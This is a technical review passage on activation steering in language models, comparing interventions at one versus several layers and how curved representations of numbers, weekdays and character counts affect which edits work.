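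An edit along the right direction, like a removal, may not last, because later layers can restore the old information from other token positions or from the rest of the same state. When a model writes a long answer, each new token gets its own states, so a single edit at the end of the prompt affects them only through attention and the words already written. Editing the states at every new token helps, but if the edit comes late in the network, the attention heads before it still use unedited states.

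Suppose an edit shifts a coordinate in one of four layers, and each later layer halves the shift. The total size of the edits is always 4.

| Edits at layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Shift after layer 4 |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.875 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 |

In this example, spreading the edit across several layers works better than making it all at the first layer and worse than making it all at the last. The example doesn't account for how few layers remain after a late edit to turn the shift into different behaviour. Still, the result of comparing one layer with several depends on which single layer the experimenter picks.

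### Twelve layers against layer 20

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, sorted tutors' responses into seven moves and trained steering vectors for each in Qwen3.5-9B. The moves are giving a hint, asking the student to justify a step, stating the answer, giving feedback, openly inviting the student to continue ("What else?"), offering a nearly complete step that lacks only a word or number, and asking about the student's confidence or confusion.

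They trained the vectors in five rounds:

1. The model writes replies to tutoring conversations with the current vectors added.
2. A larger model labels the move in each reply and discards irrelevant or garbled ones.
3. Replies with the target move form pairs with replies that show another move.
4. Training adjusts the vectors to make the first reply in each pair more likely relative to the second.

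Each move has twelve vectors, one for every second layer from 6 to 28, and training adjusts all twelve together. Fawzi and colleagues add them at the last prompt token and at every token the model generates. At a strength of 1.5, the model produced the target move in 88.9% of replies about school mathematics, 88.2% of replies about earth science, and 80.6% of replies in chats from a university course that the training data did not include.

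For the comparison, they steered at layer 20 alone, where earlier work on Qwen models had found effective interventions, and lengthened that layer's vector to match the combined size of the twelve edits. On 30 conversations, steering at twelve layers produced each of the seven target moves more often than steering at layer 20 alone (p < 0.001 for each, after correction for multiple tests). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the two versions differ in more than the number of layers.

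### What matching the total size does

Matching the combined norm of all twelve vectors at layer 20 alone puts a very large change into a single state. Fawzi and colleagues do not define "combined norm", and the size of the change depends on the definition. If the twelve vectors have the same length, adding up their lengths makes the layer-20 edit 12 times as long as any one of them. Taking the square root of the summed squares makes it about 3.5 times as long. With all twelve layers steered, relevance and fluency fell sharply once the strength exceeded 2.0, only a third above the strength used here. One layer may tolerate a larger increase than twelve do together, but even 3.5 times is a large increase.

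Steering at layer 20 could have produced this result by damaging the model's state, because a garbled reply rarely contains a recognisable hint or question. Fawzi and colleagues give no relevance or fluency scores for steering at that layer, so readers can't tell whether it failed to select the tutoring move or left the model unable to write a sensible sentence.

Their other experiments suggest that layer 20 was also not the strongest choice. Removing the vectors at layers 6 to 12 reduced control of six of the seven moves, compared with three for layers 14 to 20 and none for layers 22 to 28. The late edits thus contributed little to the twelve-layer result but still counted towards the total that the single edit had to match.

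Fawzi and colleagues also trained new vectors for each group of four layers alone. The early group stayed competitive with all twelve layers for four moves, while the late group did much worse for most moves. For some moves, the position of the layers seems to matter more than having all twelve. The early group still has four layers, so this result doesn't show that a single layer is enough.

A fairer test of whether one layer is enough would include these controls:

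- Try a range of strengths at layer 20, and compare both versions at the strength that gives the best control with equally fluent text.
- Repeat this at every candidate layer, especially the early ones, and choose the layer on separate conversations.
- Train each single-layer vector for its own layer, with the same data and number of steps.
- Add random vectors of the same lengths at one layer and at twelve, to measure how much each pattern of edits damages the text by itself.

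If intervening on twelve layers still worked better than intervening on one, that would be good evidence that one layer is not enough, but it would not show that the model normally uses twelve layers to produce a tutoring move.

### Writing style: a gain in one model and a loss in another

Steering at every layer does not always help. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tested three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. They first trained adapters, small additions to a model's weights, to produce each style. They then derived steering vectors from the adapters. If *s* is the strength of an adapter, the state at a layer is approximately

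*h*(*s*) ≈ *h*(0) + *s* · (rate of change of *h* at *s* = 0).

The rate of change depends on the prompt, so they averaged it over many prompts to get one vector per layer. A classifier then checked whether the answers showed the requested styles, alone and in combination, and the table gives the percentage that did. The last column gives the results when the adapters changed the weights at all layers, without steering vectors.

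| Model and style | One layer | All layers | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, analogies | 42.2 | 66.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, bullet points | 74.2 | 89.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, sophisticated language | 77.8 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B, analogies | 16.6 | 0.3 | 76.0 |
| Mistral 7B, bullet points | 63.5 | 64.7 | 93.8 |
| Mistral 7B, sophisticated language | 47.5 | 41.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, analogies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 61.5 |
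| Gemma 4 E2B, bullet points | 60.1 | 56.9 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, sophisticated language | 35.4 | 45.6 | 50.7 |

Steering at all layers raised the average rate across styles from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral. Most of Mistral's drop came from analogies, which almost disappeared.

Kunda and colleagues did not match the total size of the single-layer and all-layer edits, and the two sets of vectors come from different adapters. Even Qwen's gain could therefore be partly due to a larger change or better adapters.

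The last two columns are a cleaner comparison because the all-layer vectors come from the same adapters that produced the final column. In Mistral, the adapters produced analogies in 76.0% of answers and the vectors in 0.3%. Both act throughout the network, so too few layers cannot explain the gap. A change to the weights affects each state differently, whereas a fixed vector shifts every state equally. The formula is also accurate only for small changes.

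Kunda and colleagues measure how widely the vectors spread over a network with an effective layer count, 1 / Σ *p*<sub>ℓ</sub>², where *p*<sub>ℓ</sub> is layer ℓ's share of the summed squared lengths. Shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter give a count of 2.7, while equal shares over three layers give 3. The average count was 7.4 in Qwen, 11.1 in Mistral and 20.3 in Gemma. Qwen had the most concentrated vectors and the largest gain, but Gemma, with the most widely spread vectors, still did slightly better with all layers, so the count does not predict the benefit.

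### Comparing each method at its best strength

Another way to compare one layer with several is to set the steering strength separately for each. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried seven strengths and chose the one that most reduced an unwanted behaviour while keeping the text's perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times that of the unsteered text. They used perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, to measure fluency.

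The table shows their results for contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method described earlier. Each cell gives the reduction in the behaviour's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the perplexity ratio in brackets. The multi-layer version steers the last three layers.

| Model and behaviour | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic continuations | 0.022 (1.02) | 0.070 (0.95) |
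| Gemma 2 2B, anger | 0.046 (0.92) | 0.041 (0.92) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic continuations | 0.090 (0.58) | 0.114 (0.83) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic comments | 0.034 (0.57) | 0.060 (0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, anger | 0.023 (0.94) | 0.038 (1.00) |

Intervening on several layers did better than intervening on one in four of the five comparisons. Neither version reduced sycophancy in either model, or toxic comments in Gemma, by at least 0.02 while keeping the text fluent. The differences are small, and with only 50 target prompts per test, an average reduction on the toxicity task has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so most of the advantage of using several layers could be chance.

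Saadatinia and colleagues' method selects autoencoder features that are active together in neighbouring layers and point in similar directions, then adds the features' average direction at each layer. They argue that these coordinated edits stop later layers from compensating, but they do not measure the compensation. A test like Foo and Lee's joint removal over several layers could begin to measure it.

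Restricting the method to one layer weakened it in Gemma, where the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.075 to 0.057 and the text on the sycophancy task was no longer fluent. In Llama, the restriction made no difference for toxicity. On sycophancy, it raised the reduction from 0.128 to 0.193 and lowered the perplexity ratio from 1.49 to 1.04. The Llama results contradict the paper's conclusion that coordination over several layers is necessary. Both versions used the same strength, so the multi-layer edit in Llama may have been too large.

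Size also complicates their test of whether the alignment of the directions matters. At a fixed multiplier, they applied both methods to one, two, three and four layers of Gemma. With their method, the reduction in toxicity rose from 0.040 to 0.086, and the perplexity ratio stayed below 1. With contrastive activation addition, the reduction was 0.101 at one layer and stayed there as layers were added, while the perplexity ratio rose from 1.31 to 6.37.

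They take this as evidence that extra layers help only if the directions are aligned. But the reduction of 0.101 was probably a ceiling, because almost no toxicity was left to remove, and each extra layer added another full-sized vector. The difference between two groups' average states at layer 12 already includes much of the difference at layer 6, because the residual stream carries it forward. Adding both therefore shifts the state twice along the part they share. Dividing the multiplier by the number of layers would help distinguish the effect of poor alignment from that of too large a total shift.

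### The best layer depends on the input

The experiments so far edited the same layers for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, instead chose a layer for each prompt. They use a small constructed network to show why this can matter. Its state has two entries, and between layers 1 and 2 the network replaces negative entries with zero. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The table shows the state after layer 2, followed by a semicolon and a score for the desired behaviour.

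| State at layer 1 | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −8) | (0, 0); −1 | (1, 0); 1 | (1, 4); −2 |
| (0, 16) | (0, 16); −1 | (1, 10); −2 | (1, 20); 4 |

The score rises with the first entry. It falls as the second entry goes from 0 to 4, stays flat until 12, and then rises. For the first input, an edit at layer 1 improves only the first entry, because the network sets the negative second entry to zero anyway. For the second input, the same edit moves the second entry the wrong way. Each input has one layer where steering helps and another where it hurts.

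Gadgil and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about 13 traits. They measured steerability, the slope of the logit difference as the steering strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. Choosing the best layer for each question raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer for the trait. These figures are upper limits, because they chose each layer after seeing its effect, and the best of 32 or 40 layers can't do worse than a fixed one.

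In a more realistic test, a small network predicts the best layer from the text of the prompt. Using its predictions with contrastive activation addition raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. In Llama, the share of questions with positive steerability rose from 75% to 85%. So some of the wrong-way effects described in the section on behavioural traits may come from steering at an unsuitable layer. However, each layer has its own vector, so changing the layer also changes the direction.

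Gadgil and colleagues then steered at the two or three layers that the network ranked highest. They compared the average vector with one that a second network predicts for each prompt.

| Model and vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Top two layers | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.746 | 1.611 |
| Llama, input-specific | 2.098 | 2.363 | 1.192 | 1.062 |
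| Qwen, average | 1.493 | 1.675 | 2.094 | 2.061 |
| Qwen, input-specific | 1.888 | 2.071 | 1.146 | 1.029 |

Steering at a second layer helps the average vector but roughly halves the steerability of the input-specific one, possibly because the second shift overshoots. An input-specific vector already approximates the full difference between the states for two answers, so adding a second one repeats the shift. An average vector is usually shorter, so a second one is less likely to overshoot. The result also depends on the task. On longer written answers about common misconceptions, a second layer raised the input-specific vector's steerability in Llama from 3.175 to 4.761. The researchers did not match the total size of the added vectors in any of these comparisons.

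### Scaling components and training weights

Activation scaling, a method from 2024, also acts throughout a network but adds no new directions. It learns one number for each component and multiplies the component's output by it. If a feed-forward block writes (0, 2), scaling can turn this into (0, 3) or (0, 1), but never into (1, 2). The change is proportional to what the component writes on each prompt, so it varies with the input, and a component that writes nothing relevant can't contribute, however large its multiplier. If this method succeeds, that would suggest the model already computes the required signals and only their strengths need to change, whereas an added vector can introduce a signal that no component had produced.

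Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, changed models' weights so that the models would respond the same way to a plain prompt and to a version with misleading text around it, such as the user's guess at the answer. One method trains on the written output. Three others train the model's residual-stream states, feed-forward activations or attention weights to match on the two prompts. These three do this at every layer, but Gautam and colleagues conclude that they work through a single linear pathway in the residual stream. Training on the output uses a different direction.

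Training that changes every layer need not spread the learned mechanism evenly across them. Replacing the original model's whole state at one layer with the trained model's can measure how much of the improvement has reached the residual stream by that layer. Unlike a patch between two inputs to the same model, this patch may not reproduce the full effect even when applied at every token position, because the original model's later layers lack the trained weights. If it recovered most of the improvement, that would show that the states at that layer carry most of it, but not that the improvement lies along a single direction.

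## Comparing numbers: a straight direction inside a curved representation

The states for an ordered or repeating concept, such as numbers or the days of the week, often lie on a curve. A one-direction intervention moves a state in a straight line, which takes it off the curve. This may be why such interventions sometimes fail. But when a model compares two numbers, one direction for each number is nearly enough, even though the numbers' states visibly lie on a curve.

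### Helices and circles

A concept lies on a curve if the states for its values, taken in order, trace a curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a curve for the numbers 0 to 99 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They describe the state for a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every *T* numbers, so the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. Combining a circle with the steady increase in *a* gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

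To test this description, they changed the first number in a problem and then replaced its state with the fitted helix's state for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the original answer, as a percentage of the effect of patching the whole state, with each patch at its best layer. For comparison, it also shows patches built from the circles without the line, from nine principal components, and from a nine-term polynomial in *a*.

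| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |

The helix does better than the principal components for addition and subtraction, but worse for multiplication. It therefore contains most of what the model uses to add, but lacks something the model uses to multiply.

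Days of the week lie on a simpler curve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the state to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the position's angle.

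### Why one direction cannot turn Monday into every other day

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further around. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78).

A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so adding multiples of one vector to Monday can reach at most one other day. The vector (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is far outside the circle. The angle of that point is 136 degrees, compared with 154 for Thursday, so the vector moves Thursday slightly back instead of forward by a day.

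A one-direction patch has a different problem. It copies only the first coordinate, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Patching both coordinates solves both problems.

### From two numbers to one answer

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. To map its states, they used 1,000 random pairs in both orders, for a total of 2,000. At layer 13, the states for the first number form a visible curve.

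They then patched between prompts that differ in one number. For example, the source prompt contains 99 and 61, and the base prompt contains 12 and 61. After a successful patch, the model answers 12. The patch transfers the result that the first number is larger, and the model then copies the first number from the base prompt. This control is useful because a patch that carried over only the number 99 could not produce the answer 12.

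From these patches, Hindupur and colleagues reconstructed the comparison in five steps:

1. At the first number, one direction *u* in the state after layer 13 carries the number's size.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies this information to the position of the second number, where it lies along a different direction, *v*<sub>1</sub>. The head attends to the first number whatever its value.
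3. The state at the second number already carries that number's size along a direction *v*<sub>2</sub>. Adding the head's output produces a plane with one coordinate for each number.
4. Neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons and write the result along a single direction.

The table shows how often each patch produced the intended first digit, in percent, on 400 prompt pairs that were not used to find the directions.

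| Patch | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2 | – |
| *u* | 94.0 | – |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| *v*<sub>1</sub>, in the head's output | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, as two patches | 67.5 | 88.5 |
| Plane of *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> | 81.0 | 94.8 |
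| Whole state at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5 | 98.5 |
| Answer direction, layer 15 | 100.0 | 65.5 |

The plane works almost as well as the whole state at layer 14, although it has only 2 of the state's 3,584 dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also set the plane's two coordinates to values typical of chosen numbers, and the model's answers changed as they would for those numbers.

The two separate patches nearly match the plane patch. They would equal it by definition if they acted at the same site along perpendicular directions, but one acts on the head's output and the other on the state after layer 13. The comparison therefore tests whether the plane is the sum of the two signals, and it mostly is. Patching *v*<sub>1</sub> in the combined state after the attention heads, instead of in this one head's output, raises its success from 46.0% to 71.0%, so some information about the first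 number probably also arrives by other routes.

#### Trained and untrained directions

The result for *u* is harder to interpret, because patching this one direction succeeds 13 times as often as patching the whole state that contains it. Hindupur and colleagues trained *u* with DAS, which tends to inflate effects, so *u* may have more influence than the site normally has. The whole-state patch may also be weak because Qwen splits numbers into digits and the patch covers only the last digit, so in the example the state at the first digit still comes from 12. Either way, the 94.0% is weak evidence that the model normally relies on *u*.

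The evidence for *v*<sub>2</sub> is better. It is the first principal component of the states, so training on the output could not have inflated its effect. Intervening on it succeeds 81% as often as intervening on the whole state at the same site. Hindupur and colleagues chose the principal component because a DAS direction trained at that site partly encoded the result of the comparison instead of the second number.

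The answer direction at layer 15 was trained only on prompts where the first number changes. It succeeds on 100% of new prompts of that kind and on 65.5% of prompts where the second number changes. It therefore carries a result that applies to both cases, though it fits the first better.

Evidence from individual neurons makes it less likely that the plane is only a product of training. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons, six in each of layers 14 and 15, that respond to the two numbers as the five steps require. Holding these neurons at their unpatched values made the plane patch much less effective.

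### Why the curve was not needed

A simplified helix with only the line and the circle of period 10 shows how a straight direction can be enough to compare numbers. On this helix, 12 has the state (12, 0.31, 0.95) and 99 has the state (99, 0.81, −0.59). Patching only the first coordinate from 99 into 12 gives (99, 0.31, 0.95). This state is off the helix, since it combines the size of 99 with the last digit of 12, and no number has both. But any computation that uses only the first coordinate, such as a comparison of size, gives the same result for this state as for 99.

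The patched answers show a similar separation between size and last digit. When the second number was 70 in the source and 33 in the base, patching the whole state at layer 13 made the model answer 30. The patch transferred both the result of the comparison and the last digit of 70. Such mixtures are common, and the whole-state patch gave the right first digit in 98.0% of cases but the right number in only 11.5%. For *v*<sub>2</sub>, the two figures were 79.0% and 78.5%. Patching the straight direction therefore changes the comparison more selectively than patching the whole state.

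The coordinates along these directions follow the logarithm of the number more closely than the number itself, so they are not evenly spaced. Comparison is still possible because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

The test prompts also favour a straight direction, because the numbers in each prompt differed by more than 10 and a rough measure of size was enough to compare them. Telling 73 from 74 requires a finer measure, for which the model might use other parts of the curve. The account is also less complete for longer lists. With three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues found one direction for each, but in two of the three test cases the patches rarely changed the answer, though they did shift the logits.

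### Counting characters, where the model uses the curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which curvature matters. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore tracks the number of characters since the last break.

A linear probe predicts this count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Replacing the part of the state in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

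The model uses the curve to detect the end of the line. An attention head compares the current character count with the line width, which the model stores at an earlier line break. The head's attention depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current position and one from that line break. The head first rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the line break when only a few characters remain.

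A circle shows why this requires more than one dimension. Suppose the model stores a count *i* and a width *k* as unit vectors at angles of *i* and *k* degrees. If the head rotates the count by 5 degrees, the dot product is cos(*k* − *i* − 5), which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A 50-character line would give 2,500 at its end, but a 100-character line would reach the same value after only 25 characters, so no threshold would work for both.

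Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason. Placing 150 counts along one line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors longer.

In the last step of the same task, the representations are nearly straight again. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't, with an AUROC of 0.91 on real text. This resembles the comparison in Qwen, where neurons receive the sum of two signals.

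These cases suggest that an intervention should match the geometry that the next computation uses, which can change from one step of a task to the next. In Claude, an attention head multiplies two representations and depends on their curvature. In Qwen, the attention head only copies a number, and feed-forward neurons make the comparison. Since these are different models, the contrast could also come from how each was trained. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results support this link between geometry and computation more directly, because they applied the same kinds of patch to several tasks and found that the helix worked much better for some than for others.

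### Steering along the curve

If a computation uses a curve, an intervention can follow it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with weekdays, months, letters and ages. Unlike the traits that Raval and colleagues steered along curves, these concepts have a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the layer 28 states for each value and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's state with 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between two values.

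On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In the seven-day circle above, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. If each point is assigned to the day with the nearest angle, Tuesday and Wednesday each take up only 14% of this path, compared with a third of the curved one.

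To compare the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight one. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far along the straight paths. Both paths start and end at the same states, so the curved path is better only for the values in between, and either path can turn Monday into Thursday.

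The curve also passes through the average state for every day in between, where we should expect normal outputs. It is less clear whether the stretches between these averages represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment in the same model but steered at layer 2. The output stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they steered at a layer close to the output, with few layers left to process the state.

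They also tested whether the position between two days represents the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Each prompt stopped where an hour would come next, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and a step the other way made it 1.1 hours later. The weekday and the time of day are stored at the same token, but changing them requires different interventions.

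Successful patches on a circle don't show that the model calculates by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months on a circle, but it finds the answer by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converting 14 to February. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' successful patches, because changing the month on the circle would also change the number that goes into the sum.

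### The direction of a moving ball

Video models provide a more extreme contrast. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tried to change how V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, represents the direction in which a ball rolls. Neurons that respond to particular directions of motion form a circle, but changing the model's state only in the plane of that circle did not steer the model effectively.

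They therefore trained a series of linear probes for the direction of motion, removing each probe's directions before fitting the next, as Jiang did. Steering with a single probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the target, hardly better than the 90 degrees expected by chance. Steering with all the probes reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees.

The second figure follows largely from the method, which chooses the new state so that all the steering probes give the target direction. In a stricter test, Joseph and colleagues measured the result with a separate probe trained on different videos. Its error was 82.9 degrees without steering, above 50 degrees with one to five steering probes, and 11.9 degrees with 20. Each probe uses two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the angle, so reducing the error to 11.9 degrees required 40 dimensions.

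Both tests measure what a probe decodes, not what the model does. The state may contain many copies of the direction of motion, like the fact stored twice in Jiang's example. A probe that combines all the copies will barely respond when an experimenter changes only one. But a later layer that uses only one copy could respond fully to a change in two dimensions, so changing the model's predictions may take far fewer than the 40 dimensions needed to move the probe.
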